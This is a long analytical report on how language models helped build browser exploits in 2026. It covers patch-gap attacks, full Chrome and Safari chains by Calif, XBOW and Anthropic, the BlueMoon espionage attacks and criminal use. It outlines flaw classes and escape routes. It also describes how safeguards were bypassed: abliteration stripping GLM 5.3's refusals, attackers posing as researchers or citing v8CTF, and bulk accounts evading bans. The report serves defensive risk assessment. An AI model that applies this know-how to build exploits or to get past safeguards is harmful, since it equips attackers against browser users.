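Anthropic's comparison suggests a similar lag for GLM 5.3, which succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April. Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That put the release of the weights a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement.

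The two models may not be quite as close as Anthropic's comparison suggests. Mythos Preview succeeded in only 14 per cent of attempts there, but its ExploitBench results from May suggest it may have succeeded in nearly 30 per cent of all runs. The conditions must have differed, and those in Anthropic's comparison may have held back the stronger model more. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits when people worry about open ones.

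Mozilla used those months well, making 423 fixes in April, well before the open model GLM 5.3 was released. But it had not found the escape flaw, which was still there when the model became available.

Safeguards did little to slow the researchers down. CAISI found that GLM 5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Ament and colleagues presented their attacks on Firefox as a security exercise. GLM 5.3 did not refuse, and none of the companies that ran it for them intervened. A model more likely to refuse would not have solved the problem, because people can edit the weights. Anthropic used a technique called abliteration to suppress GLM 5.3's tendency to refuse, and the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

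Even a small open model can help build exploits from known flaws. According to Kumari, Anthropic gave one such model, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined them into an exploit in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a person's attention. Hacktron says a complete attack on Chrome takes three flaws, so this exploit probably didn't escape the process sandbox.

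Defenders can download the same models. A small project that has no agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI can search its own code with GLM 5.3. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more. For N-days, though, the defender has already found the flaw, so the model's help comes too late, and protection depends on how fast the fix reaches users.

### Releasing fixes faster

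The table shows how long an exploit would work against even the most diligent users if the attacker started building it as soon as the fix became public. The 19-day figure is the median gap in Anthropic's study, and the two shorter times for building an exploit come from Epoch AI's study. The other figures are assumptions.

| Time to build the exploit | Fix released after 19 days | After 7 days | After 2 days |
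|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| 2 days | 17 days | 5 days | Not exposed |
| 12 hours | 18.5 days | 6.5 days | 1.5 days |

When exploits took a month to build, all three release speeds protected people who updated promptly. Now the length of exposure depends mostly on release speed. Releasing a fix in seven days instead of 19 cuts exposure by 12 days, while a model that builds an exploit in 12 hours instead of two days adds only a day and a half. Browser makers can therefore still reduce exposure a lot by releasing faster, even though they can't release every fix before the model has built an exploit.

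Ament and colleagues doubt that weekly updates are fast enough and want fixes to move more quickly from test versions to the released browser. That would leave less time to discover whether a fix breaks websites or adds a flaw of its own. Users would also have to restart their browsers more often, and companies that check each update before installing it would either have more checking to do or fall further behind.

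Faster releases do not help people using Windows 8.1, macOS 10.14 or older versions of either, because Firefox 159 does not run on those systems. Tamindir reports that Mozilla directs these users to an old version of Firefox that it will update only until March 2027. After that, any fix to code that the old version shares with newer ones could help attackers target these users, who will never receive the fix.

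### Hiding and staggering fixes

Browser makers can also publish less until the update is ready. Mozilla already withholds some regression tests until it has distributed the fix, because a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw. Withholding tests helps only a little against a capable model. When Anthropic removed those tests from its experiment, Mythos Preview still triggered 14 of the 18 flaws. Neutral descriptions of fixes don't help much either, since GLM 5.3 identified the security fixes in Firefox's public code without being told which ones they were.

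Ament and colleagues go further and suggest that developers keep the fix itself private until they are ready to release it. Attackers could then start work on an exploit only on release day, and people who updated at once would be safe. But an open-source project depends on outsiders who read and test its code, and they would see security fixes only after their release. Other browsers built on the same code would also get the fixes late, unless the developers shared them in confidence. After the release, an attacker could still find the fix by comparing the old and new compiled programs, as Mythos Preview did with Windows.

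On 29 October, Mozilla announced that it wants to publish fixes for different layers of the browser at different times (Thomas, *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*). If fixes for a content-process flaw and a sandbox escape are visible together, an attacker gets clues to the whole exploit chain. Firefox 159 contained both kinds, and 13 of its 167 fixes were for sandbox escapes. By separating them, Mozilla aims to give an attacker who works out one flaw less help in finding the other.

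Staggering delays some fixes, and anyone who independently finds one of the unfixed flaws can exploit it in the meantime. The plan also wouldn't have stopped GLM 5.3 in Epoch AI's study, because the model did not take its escape from a published fix. Staggering makes attacks harder only if escapes are hard to find without clues from published fixes. It is therefore a useful addition to Mozilla's own search for escapes, but a poor substitute for it.

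Xiao and colleagues think a more lasting solution is to have fewer flaws to fix. They recommend memory-safe languages and protections that rule out whole classes of exploit. Mozilla's frozen prototypes are one example. But a browser maker would need years to apply these measures to all its old code.

### Updating programs that contain a browser

None of this helps users of Discord or Slack until the makers of those programs adopt the new Chromium. They have reasons to delay, since each new version has to be tested and can break something in their program. Chrome's move to a major release every two weeks gives them twice as many versions to keep up with. A company that skips a few releases to save work leaves its users with flaws that Google has already published fixes for, which is riskier than it was in 2025 now that an exploit can cost $20.

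Turning on the process sandbox gives partial protection that doesn't depend on constant updates. Slack's Chromium was older than Discord's in Hacktron's list, but because of Slack's sandbox, an attacker would have needed one more flaw to reach the rest of the computer. The sandbox would not have protected the company messages in Slack itself, which may be all an attacker wants.

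## July to October 2026: complete attacks on current browsers

Epoch AI spent around $100,000 attacking Chrome without success. Three other teams got through Chrome's defences in 2026, using flaws they had found themselves with the help of language models. Calif published its attack in July. XBOW, a startup that builds AI agents for security testing, published one on 13 October, and on 27 October Anthropic published an attack by an unreleased Claude model.

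All three teams attacked Chrome with its normal protections on, so their results don't share the main weakness of the March experiment. But because security researchers worked on each attack, the results are much better evidence of what a model can do for experts than of what it can do for beginners.

### Taking over the renderer

The three attacks all began in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Calif and XBOW each used a flaw in Maglev, one of V8's JIT compilers.

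Calif's flaw affected how V8 frees memory that a page no longer uses. V8 checks new objects more often than old ones, so it keeps a record of old objects that refer to new ones. When a script stores a small whole number, Maglev can skip updating this record, because a number doesn't refer to anything. Calif found a case in which Maglev skipped an update that V8 needed. V8 could then free an object that was still in use, causing a use-after-free.

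According to IlSoftware.it's *Chrome violato in 6 giorni con l'AI*, the flaw XBOW exploited came from Maglev treating a number object as fixed when a script could still change it. XBOW used this to bypass the checks on a list's length, and could then read and write memory inside the V8 sandbox. The mistake resembles the V8 developers' invented example, in which a script shortens a list while a function is processing it.

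Calif found its V8 flaws around the beginning of April, and XBOW found another in the same compiler four months later. Google fixed a record number of Chrome vulnerabilities in between, but this heavily searched part of the browser still contained flaws worth looking for.

Each team then had to get past the V8 sandbox. Calif used two more vulnerabilities, one in a feature that connects WebAssembly to JavaScript's way of waiting for slow tasks, and one that leaked information from memory. XBOW used a flaw in the decoder for animated WebP images. A script could make the decoder apply one image's dimensions to another image's data and write past the end of the memory reserved for the picture. The V8 sandbox can't stop this because it only confines corruption that starts among V8's own objects, and the image decoder runs elsewhere in the renderer.

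Anthropic's model also needed a second flaw. According to IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic Claude trova e concatena exploit reali contro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows*, this flaw let the model escape V8's memory region and revealed enough information to defeat address randomisation. The model then used return-oriented programming to take control of the renderer.

### Three routes out of the renderer

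Calif moved from the renderer to the GPU process by using one flaw to read the GPU process's memory and another to take control of it. The attack worked on Windows, and Calif also showed a way to compromise the GPU process on Linux, where its protections are harder to defeat. Chrome restricts the GPU process too, so Calif would have needed another step to reach the user's files.

XBOW escaped the sandbox through Crashpad, Chrome's crash reporter. Crashpad runs outside the sandbox and reads the memory of a process it has paused, relying on that process being unable to change its own memory. XBOW found a way to keep part of the process running, changed the memory while Crashpad was reading it, and caused a stray write in Crashpad. This completed a full chain, which let the web page open the Windows Calculator, a harmless demonstration that researchers traditionally use. A criminal could have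 run malware instead.

Anthropic's model attacked the browser process directly. A timing error in CacheStorage, which websites use to keep files on the user's computer, let the model read some of that process's memory. A use-after-free in FedCM, a feature for logging in to one site with an account from another, then let it run code outside the process sandbox. Calculator opened on a Mac with a standard copy of Chrome a few seconds after the page loaded, with no further clicks from the user.

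These routes had little in common. A compromised renderer can attack the code that handles graphics, storage, logins or crash reports, so if Google fixes a mistake in one, an attacker may still escape through another. Firefox's frozen prototypes blocked a whole method of attack, but no similarly simple change would have stopped all three escapes.

Sandbox escapes also turned out to be less scarce than brokers' prices had suggested. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google assigned 62 CVE identifiers to flaws found by Anthropic's project. Of these, 13 were sandbox escapes and 21 could help an attacker compromise the renderer. If every renderer flaw worked with every escape, there would be 273 pairs, and fixing one escape would remove only 21 of them. The number of usable pairs was probably much smaller, because many of the flaws might be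 impractical to exploit, and Anthropic described only one complete chain against Chrome.

### Stealing data in Safari without code execution

Anthropic's Safari attack began with a use-after-free in the browser's JavaScript engine. Safari's Gigacage defence keeps certain kinds of data in separate areas of memory, but the model combined several flaws to gain access to all of the process's memory. It then changed a value to switch off the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. The attack didn't run any of the attacker's own instructions on the processor.

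A malicious page could then read the victim's browsing history and cookies. It could also send requests to sites where the victim was logged in and read the replies, which might include email or bank details, according to the Italian news report *Anthropic* (2026).

A test that counted only full chains would have scored this attack as a failure, even though a thief might want only the victim's email and bank details. The method would be less useful against desktop Chrome, where an attacker can't switch off site isolation just by changing a value in the renderer.

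### What the models did and what people decided

Calif's researchers chose which information to give the models, and they consider this the decisive factor in finding the flaws. They asked a model for a shortlist of flaws that looked exploitable, then discussed each candidate with it until they could confirm or reject it. They found the flaws in the GPU process this way with Google's Gemini. They didn't use agents that explored Chrome's code on their own for the search.

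The models did most of the repetitive work of making the exploit reliable. Claude and Codex arranged memory and adjusted the heap sprays with little guidance, while the researchers set a target for reliability and checked the results. Calif says its researchers could have done this themselves, given enough time.

The researchers could read the GPU process's memory only as the positions of points in a picture, and they didn't know how to turn those positions back into exact data. Claude also suggested the solution, Sterbenz's lemma, a result about computer arithmetic. Computers often round the result when they subtract one fractional number from another, but the lemma guarantees that x − y is exact whenever y/2 ≤ x ≤ 2y. This let the researchers recover the data without rounding errors.

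Claude got stuck when it had to move the exploit from a JavaScript shell to the full browser. The shell version used a testing function that isn't available in Chrome. Claude tried many ways to replace it without success, then solved the problem immediately after a researcher gave it a hint of a few words. Anthropic's Firefox tests ended at the shell, so they left out this step. Calif's experience suggests that a model with a working shell exploit may still need an expert's help to make the exploit work in a browser.

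XBOW made heavier use of agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and drafted the exploit's stages. People chose the targets, provided context, checked the agents' conclusions and decided which flaws to combine, according to Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*.

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW stressed that the team had used a good deal of human expertise and judgement. Playtech concludes that a model could not reproduce the whole attack without specialists. Dolan-Gavitt's caution is particularly credible because XBOW could more easily sell agents that didn't need experts. It also agrees with OpenAI's finding in July that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. In August the same model helped carry out a complete attack on Chrome, but it was working with XBOW's researchers and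 software.

The human contribution to Anthropic's attacks is less clear. Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi* reports that the company's researchers ran many agents in parallel over several months. Some agents read code while others looked for ways around a program's restrictions. Anthropic says the model needed only a few initial instructions and little human help, but doesn't explain what the researchers contributed at each step. A little help can matter a lot. Calif's hint was only a few words long, but Claude had made no progress without it.

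News reports also differ on what Anthropic concluded. According to Mynavi News, the company claimed anyone could now develop such exploits without human involvement. IT-Administrator's *KI baut Zero-Click-Exploit für den Linux-Kernel* reports the weaker conclusion that models can combine flaws into working exploits with little human involvement. Only the weaker conclusion fits the evidence, because Anthropic's own specialists ran the project.

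### Speed, cost and reliability

| | Calif | XBOW | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Chrome on Windows | Chrome on Windows | Chrome on macOS |
| Flaws in the chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Where it ended | GPU process, still restricted | Outside the process sandbox | Outside the process sandbox |
| Time | About three months, part-time | Six days | Several months for the whole project |
| Cost of using models | No figure given | About $40,000 | No figure given |
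| Reliability | About 100% | No figure given | No figure given |
| Response from Google | $117,000 in rewards | $250,000 reward | Fixed the flaws and credited Anthropic for several |

XBOW estimates that four specialists would once have needed six to nine months to build such a chain. Its founder, Oege de Moor, said a former intelligence specialist had told him it would take about six months. Both figures are close to Calif's estimate of six months to a year. Their agreement makes the estimates more believable, though all three rest on memory or judgement.

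If XBOW's estimate is right, developing its chain took between a thirtieth and a forty-fifth of the usual time. The cost probably fell by less. XBOW's $40,000 covers only the use of the model. If four people also worked ten hours a day for the six days, at $100 an hour, their labour would add $24,000, for a total of $64,000. Four specialists working 160 hours a month for six to nine months would cost $384,000 to $576,000 at the same rate. On these assumptions, the model cut the cost by a factor of six to nine.

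The six days may also leave out work an attacker would need to do. Calif had a working demonstration of its chain in early May, but it failed too often, and the researchers spent a few more weeks improving it on and off. XBOW's chain may have been at a similar stage after six days, or it may already have been reliable.

Better models explain at most part of the difference between Calif's three months and XBOW's six days. Calif's team worked part-time and began with models from the spring, whereas XBOW had GPT-5.6 Sol and its own system for running agents in parallel. XBOW's team may also have had more relevant experience.

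Chrome's defences still made the work much harder. In Calif's *MAD Bugs*, Claude built an exploit within hours for Ladybird, a new browser with few such protections. Calif explains that any one of three layers in Safari would have stopped the same exploit: Gigacage, the processor's check on the addresses a program jumps to, and the process sandbox. Chrome has equivalent layers. Exploits for Chrome took days or months rather than hours, which roughly suggests how much these layers slow an attack, although the projects differed in other ways too.

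### How far the browser makers confirmed the attacks

Google's $250,000 payment is strong evidence that XBOW's chain worked. The payment was the first of that size for a full chain under rules Google introduced in April 2026. Google released the fixes between August and September. Playtech gives 152.0.7977.82 as the first safe version, while IlSoftware.it says only that Chrome 153 and later are safe. XBOW estimates that about a billion people using Chrome on Windows could have been vulnerable before the fixes, but found no sign that anyone had used the attack against them.

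The public evidence for Anthropic's chain is stronger for the individual flaws than for the complete attack. Google rated all 62 flaws high or critical and had fixed them by Chrome 156, released on 20 October. Its release notes credit Anthropic's researchers, "assisted by Claude", with several of them. Apple fixed the main Safari flaw in version 26.5.2 of its iPhone and iPad software and also credited Claude. These records don't show how reliably the model's exploits worked. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes that Anthropic published the results itself and that nobody has independently repeated them.

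The October report doesn't appear to settle Anthropic's April claims either. Carlini and colleagues had set a 135-day limit for publishing the files behind their two browser hashes, which would have run out by 20 August if Anthropic had reported the flaws by 7 April. Mynavi News says the October report followed a similar timetable, with 90 days for the software's maker to produce a fix and another 45 before Anthropic published details. But neither Mynavi News nor Kumari mentions a file that matches one of the April hashes.

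Anthropic hasn't named the model behind the October attacks. The Chrome chain makes the April claims more plausible because it shows a Claude model doing the kind of work Anthropic had described. But it can't prove that Mythos Preview had done such work by April.

### Faster experts and capable novices

The three projects are strong evidence that models help experts build browser exploits much faster, but they provide little evidence about novices. Quang Luong, who found Calif's flaws, had almost no experience with browsers, but he worked at a security company and could discuss the models' suggestions with colleagues. His success suggests that models can help a security researcher move into a new specialty. Someone who has never written an exploit would have much more to learn.

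A novice could try to make up for missing judgement by paying for more attempts. In a hypothetical example, an attack requires 20 decisions, and a model working alone gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. It would get all 20 right in about 36 per cent of attempts. An expert who caught nine out of ten mistakes would raise that to about 90 per cent. But a novice who paid for three attempts, and could test each exploit on their own computer, would have about a 74 per cent chance of at least one success.

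Repeated attempts help only if the model makes different mistakes each time. Claude tried many strategies but failed to move Calif's exploit into the browser. If a model always misses the same idea, a novice with a large budget will keep paying for the same failure. A stronger model might have found the idea without a hint, so each new model could change whether a novice can succeed this way.

The novice's chances also depend on the starting point. In its June study of exploits built from published fixes, Anthropic wrote that the shortage of people with reverse-engineering skills had largely stopped holding attackers back. This is consistent with XBOW's caution, because the fixes showed the models where to look, and the models attacked only a JavaScript shell. XBOW's researchers had to choose among many parts of Chrome and find flaws that would work together across several layers.

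The best evidence for novice uplift therefore comes from elsewhere. Anthropic engineers without formal security training had obtained working exploits from Mythos Preview overnight, though Carlini and colleagues didn't say whether any were for browsers. GLM 5.3 attacked Firefox for Epoch AI without help, so a novice could perhaps have run the same attack. But researchers had designed that setup, and it failed against Chrome. To find out whether novices can build full chains, researchers would have to give people without exploit experience a current browser and a model, and let them make the decisions that Calif's and XBOW's researchers made.

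Ordinary users could face more attacks even if novices never learn to do this. A team of four that needs six to nine months for each Chrome chain can build one or two a year. At six days each, it could in theory build 60. The real number would be much lower, because the team would run out of suitable flaws and browser makers would fix some before it could use them. For example, according to OpenAI's account in Kumari's article, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that GPT-5.5 had found two days before the 2026 Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, where nobody demonstrated a Firefox exploit. Still, if professional teams produced even a few more chains a year, prices could fall far enough for more criminals to buy one, and those buyers wouldn't need to use a model themselves.

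## What attackers have been seen to do in 2026

Calif, XBOW and Anthropic told the browser makers about the flaws they exploited, but real attackers don't, so investigators have to work from malicious emails, captured code and AI companies' records of how people use their models. In May 2026, Google described a zero-day exploit that criminals had probably built with a language model, but its target was not a browser. In September, several espionage groups attacked Chrome users with a full exploit chain. One security company found signs that a model had helped write the code, but could not confirm it.

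### A criminal zero-day in May

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a plan by prominent cybercriminals to attack many targets at once. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. The attackers still needed a valid username and password for each target.

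Google was highly confident that a model had helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think they had used its own model, Gemini. The script contained neat help menus, an invented severity score and long explanations like those in a programming tutorial. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then had a model write the code.

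The type of flaw fits Google's explanation. The tool's developers had written in an exception that let the program accept something it should have checked. Fuzzers tend to miss such errors. A model can read the code and detect that the exception defeats the code's purpose, but so can a careful human reader.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls this the first confirmed case, which is a stronger claim than Google's own. It also reports that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with their use of the exploit. Google thinks it may have stopped the attack by discovering the plan, and the maker of the affected tool has fixed the flaw.

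The case is weak evidence about browsers because the criminals did not have to corrupt memory, build exploit primitives or escape a sandbox. It does show that criminals were trying to use models for zero-days. Some state groups were interested too. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Other attackers tried giving a model a collection of more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases to learn from. The targets Google names in this research include router software and a file-transfer system, but no browser.

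### The BlueMoon attacks on Chrome

On 9 September, the security company Volexity reported that two Chinese groups were using the same zero-day exploits against Chrome and Windows. *Mind the (Patch) Gap, Part 2* (Cash and Lancaster, 2026) reports that a third Chinese group used them on 3 and 4 September. *Once in a BlueMoon*, by the security company Proofpoint, traces the attacks back to 28 August and names the set of exploits BlueMoon.

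| First seen | Group | Known targets | What the attackers installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August | TA412 | US non-governmental organisations, mining companies and commodity traders | A browser extension that steals cookies and records typing |
| 2 September | UNK_LateNight | US aerospace companies | ShadowPad, a program for remote control and spying |
| 2 September | UNK_DoubleCheck | A Vietnamese manufacturer | A program that downloads further malware |
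| 3 September | UNK_QuietRacket | Government, consulting and finance in Indonesia and Singapore | Custom malware of unknown purpose |
| 3 September | UTA0565 | Asian government bodies | CLEANGULP, a previously unknown type of malware |

The first four rows come from Proofpoint and the last from Volexity. The companies name groups independently, so two rows could describe the same people. Proofpoint links three of its four groups to China, two of them tentatively or under temporary names, and has not attributed UNK_DoubleCheck to any country. The Record reports that Proofpoint suspects two more groups of using BlueMoon.

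BlueMoon was a full chain that began with a type confusion in V8's JIT compilers. The compilers sped up sorting a list by using code designed for one kind of item, but a script could change the kind of item during the sort. V8 then treated references as whole numbers, which gave the attacker exploit primitives inside the V8 sandbox. A second flaw, involving WebAssembly, let the attacker escape that sandbox and run code in the renderer. A third, in the Windows kernel, gave the renderer enough rights to start a program outside the process sandbox.

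Both Chrome flaws were in the patch gap. According to IlSoftware.it's *BlueMoon*, the Chromium project received a report of the first on 4 August and added a fix to its public code three days later. TA412's first known attack came 21 days after the fix became public and six days before it reached the stable version of Chrome on 3 September. Proofpoint thinks BlueMoon's developer probably worked from the public fixes, as the models did in Anthropic's and Epoch AI's tests.

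The Windows exploit's file carries a 2025 date that does not appear to be forged, and the exploit works only on older versions, such as Windows 10 and the first release of Windows 11. Proofpoint infers that the developer added an existing Windows exploit to the new Chrome ones. If so, the developer needed new exploits only for the renderer, the part that models had learned to attack first.

### Signs of a model in BlueMoon

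Proofpoint found several signs of AI-assisted development in the code, including detailed comments on why earlier versions had failed and what later changes must not break. One comment referred to a handover document in Markdown, a simple text format that AI agents often use to pass information between sessions. Another sign was a message with a request for whoever was testing the exploit to copy the complete log from the page and send it back.

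A model that could not run Chrome might well ask a person to do this, but so might a programmer working with a remote colleague. People also write handover notes and comment their code. Proofpoint concludes that no single item proves a model's involvement. Together, the signs make AI assistance plausible, but do not show how much of the exploit a model wrote or whether the developer could have written it without one.

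The speed of the work is even weaker evidence that the developer used a model. Three weeks is far less than the six months to a year that Calif estimates for a Chrome chain, but Calif's estimate includes finding the flaws. BlueMoon's developer could read about both Chrome flaws in the public code and apparently already had the Windows exploit. A skilled team might have done the rest in three weeks without a model.

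Proofpoint also sees a possible sign of falling costs in how the groups used BlueMoon. By default, the exploit ran a conspicuous command that security software could easily notice, whereas owners of expensive exploits normally take more care. However, these exploits would lose much of their value once Google released the fixes, so anyone who expected the fixes within days had good reason to use the exploits quickly and carelessly, whatever they had cost.

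Proofpoint is almost certain that the copies of BlueMoon came from one source. It doesn't know how the groups got them, but suggests a commercial supplier or a central state organisation may have provided them. If a model did help develop BlueMoon, its help to one developer gave several groups a new weapon, even though most of their members may never have used the model.

### Browser zero-days in 2026

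On 9 November, Google fixed a flaw in the part of Chrome that handles XML, a format for structured data. It was the eighth Chrome zero-day that attackers were known to have used in 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*). *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that there were also eight in all of 2025. Chrome had seven in 2024 and 14 in 2021.

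Eight in a little over ten months is a pace of about nine a year, so the count had barely changed. These figures cover only Chrome. They also conflict with Google's annual review, which implies a total of at most eight for all browsers in 2025. Chrome alone had eight by this count, and Apple also fixed WebKit zero-days that year. The two counts probably use different rules or records.

With such small numbers, chance can create an apparent rise or hide a real one. If flaws used by attackers were discovered independently at an average of eight a year, about one year in nine would still have 12 or more. If the true average rose to ten, about one year in three would still have eight or fewer. Real counts probably vary even more, because attackers often use several flaws in one chain.

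A zero-day count is also a poor measure of the number of attackers. At least four groups used BlueMoon, which relied on only two Chrome flaws. Those flaws are also hard to classify as zero-days or N-days, because they were visible in Chromium's public code before Chrome users had a patch.

The count also includes only attacks that defenders notice. CyberInsider reports that Volexity detected BlueMoon on 1 September while watching for phishing against non-governmental organisations. Quieter attacks might stay hidden for months, so the count for 2026 could grow after the year ends. A higher count might only mean that attackers have become careless or defenders have got better at catching them.

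More people are also looking for flaws before attackers use them. Google (2026) lists 327 security fixes in Chrome 152, released in August, and Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 230 in Chrome 153, released in September. Some of these fixes may have broken exploits that attackers were using or preparing. Attackers could therefore be finding more flaws but losing them sooner, which would keep the count steady.

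Some flaws, however, remain exploitable long after their discovery. Google had known about one of the critical flaws in the August list, in Chrome's graphics code, since 27 March. Anyone who found it independently in April would have had about four months to use it.

Even a clear rise would not show that models had caused it. Spyware vendors might have gained customers, or one supplier might have started selling to more groups. Investigators need evidence from the code or from an AI company's records to identify a model's part. For the eighth Chrome zero-day, Google did not disclose who was behind the attacks or how the exploit worked, so outsiders had no such evidence to examine.

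### What remains after the exploit works

The BlueMoon groups still had to get their victims to open a web page. TA412 posed as students looking for internships, and sometimes exchanged several messages with a target before sending a link. UNK_LateNight sent fake business enquiries to aerospace companies. UNK_DoubleCheck wrote from an already compromised government email account. UTA0565 copied the China Digital Times news website and imitated the site of the Center for American Progress, a US think tank.

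Each group also needed web addresses, servers and malware. TA412's exploit let it run a program on the victim's computer, but the group wanted lasting access to the victim's browsing, so it installed an extension disguised as a Google Gemini assistant. The installer had to bypass Chrome's check for changed settings, close the browser and reopen it with the same tabs. The extension also needed a server to receive the stolen data and send new commands.

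Reliability depended on the victim's computer as well as the exploit. BlueMoon checked the version of Windows before attacking the kernel, and couldn't continue on a version it didn't support. In a hypothetical campaign, an attacker sends 1,000 emails and 50 people open the link. Of these, 35 use Chrome or a related browser on Windows, ten of those have a suitable version of Windows, and the exploit works on eight. A model that made the exploit perfectly reliable would add two victims, while one that wrote emails persuasive enough to double clicks would add eight.

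Models can help with that part too. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers use them to map the staff of large organisations, including finance and security departments, which makes it easier to write a convincing email to the right person. Help with writing exploits may therefore be only part of what a model adds to an attack.

Finally, the attacker has to keep access without being caught. BlueMoon's default download command gave security software several chances to detect it, and UTA0565 replaced that step. An attacker can test a new version against common security products, but often won't know what else a particular organisation is monitoring. Spies may only want the stolen documents, but criminals still have to sell what they steal, empty an account or extort the victim, and a better browser exploit does little to help with that.

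### States, spyware vendors and criminals

Commercial spyware vendors are probably well placed to gain from models. They already have experts, customers and working malware, and the Chrome projects of 2026 showed that models could save experts a lot of time. Vendors also have to replace parts of their products whenever a browser or phone maker fixes a flaw. Google counted 15 mobile zero-days in 2025, up from nine in 2024 but below the 17 of 2023. Google says better defences have forced some attackers to chain more flaws together. If models reduce the work needed for each part of a chain, vendors would save more work on longer chains.

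Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a large iPhone exploit kit, with 23 exploits arranged in five full chains, for iOS versions released between 2019 and 2023. AI models could make such a kit easier to extend, but its owner could already attack many older phones without AI.

States with their own exploit writers mainly gain speed from AI, and they can buy or share exploits they don't build. Exploits also spread between customers and vendors. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) reports that the Russian-backed group APT29 was suspected of attacking visitors to Mongolian government websites with the same exploits that the vendors Intellexa and NSO used. The flaws were N-days by then.

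Criminals could gain the ability to exploit browsers, which few of them now have, but they also have cheaper options. Browser exploit kits were common in mass crime when many people used Internet Explorer with the Flash and Java add-ons. IlSoftware.it explains that sandboxes, process isolation and automatic updates then made a reliable exploit chain much more expensive. Proofpoint expects financially motivated groups to adopt BlueMoon eventually, though by then they would be attacking people who had not updated.

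Criminals can also get passwords and cookies without exploiting the browser. Microsoft's *ACR Stealer* (2026) reports increased activity between late April and mid-June by attackers using "ClickFix" lures, which trick people into running a harmful command, often by presenting it as the fix for a technical problem. The attackers stole browser passwords, documents and the tokens that keep people logged in. Because the victim starts the program, the attacker doesn't need to escape the process sandbox, and updating the browser doesn't prevent the attack.

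Ordinary phishing is even simpler. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a campaign on 5 May that used ChatGPT's name to lead people to a page that collected their card details. The criminals needed a believable page and people willing to enter their card numbers.

Suppose, for illustration, that each victim is worth $20 to a criminal. On the earlier assumptions about labour, XBOW's Chrome chain cost about $64,000, so a criminal would need 3,200 victims to recover that. An exploit that cost $1,000, as each of GLM 5.3's successful attacks on Firefox did, would need 50. Delivery and malware would add to both figures, and phishing might still earn more. But if Chrome exploits became that cheap, their price alone would no longer deter criminals.

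### Limits on access to models

AI companies try to keep their strongest hacking models away from attackers. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI offers its specialised security models to approved users through Daybreak. More widely available models have safeguards that block many requests for exploits.

OpenAI's standard filters stopped GPT-5.5 in the ExploitGym tests, but those tests used ordinary prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that some real attackers had posed as security experts and made up stories about legitimate research. BlueMoon's code refers repeatedly to v8CTF, a Google programme that pays people for exploits against V8. Proofpoint could not tell whether the developer had used the programme's test system or had mentioned it to get past a model's safeguards.

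This pretext would be hard for a model to detect, because an honest entrant and a spy would ask for much the same exploit and then use it differently. Checking the user's identity and employer is therefore more useful than judging the request alone, although it shuts out honest researchers who cannot prove who they are. An approved user could still misuse the model or lose control of their account.

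Attackers also get around the limits on ordinary accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that they use intermediaries to get anonymous access to premium models, and automated systems to register new accounts in bulk. They also exploit free trials and switch between accounts, which keeps their costs down. Google disables accounts that it catches misusing Gemini, but a banned attacker may already have another. This is not evidence that attackers have got into Glasswing or Daybreak.

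Monitoring still has some value, since Google learned of APT45's thousands of prompts by monitoring how people used its model. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately avoids both the refusals and the monitoring. Google has not identified the model behind the May exploit, and nobody has established which model, if any, helped write BlueMoon. Neither case therefore shows whether an attacker got past a company's safeguards or used a model that had none.
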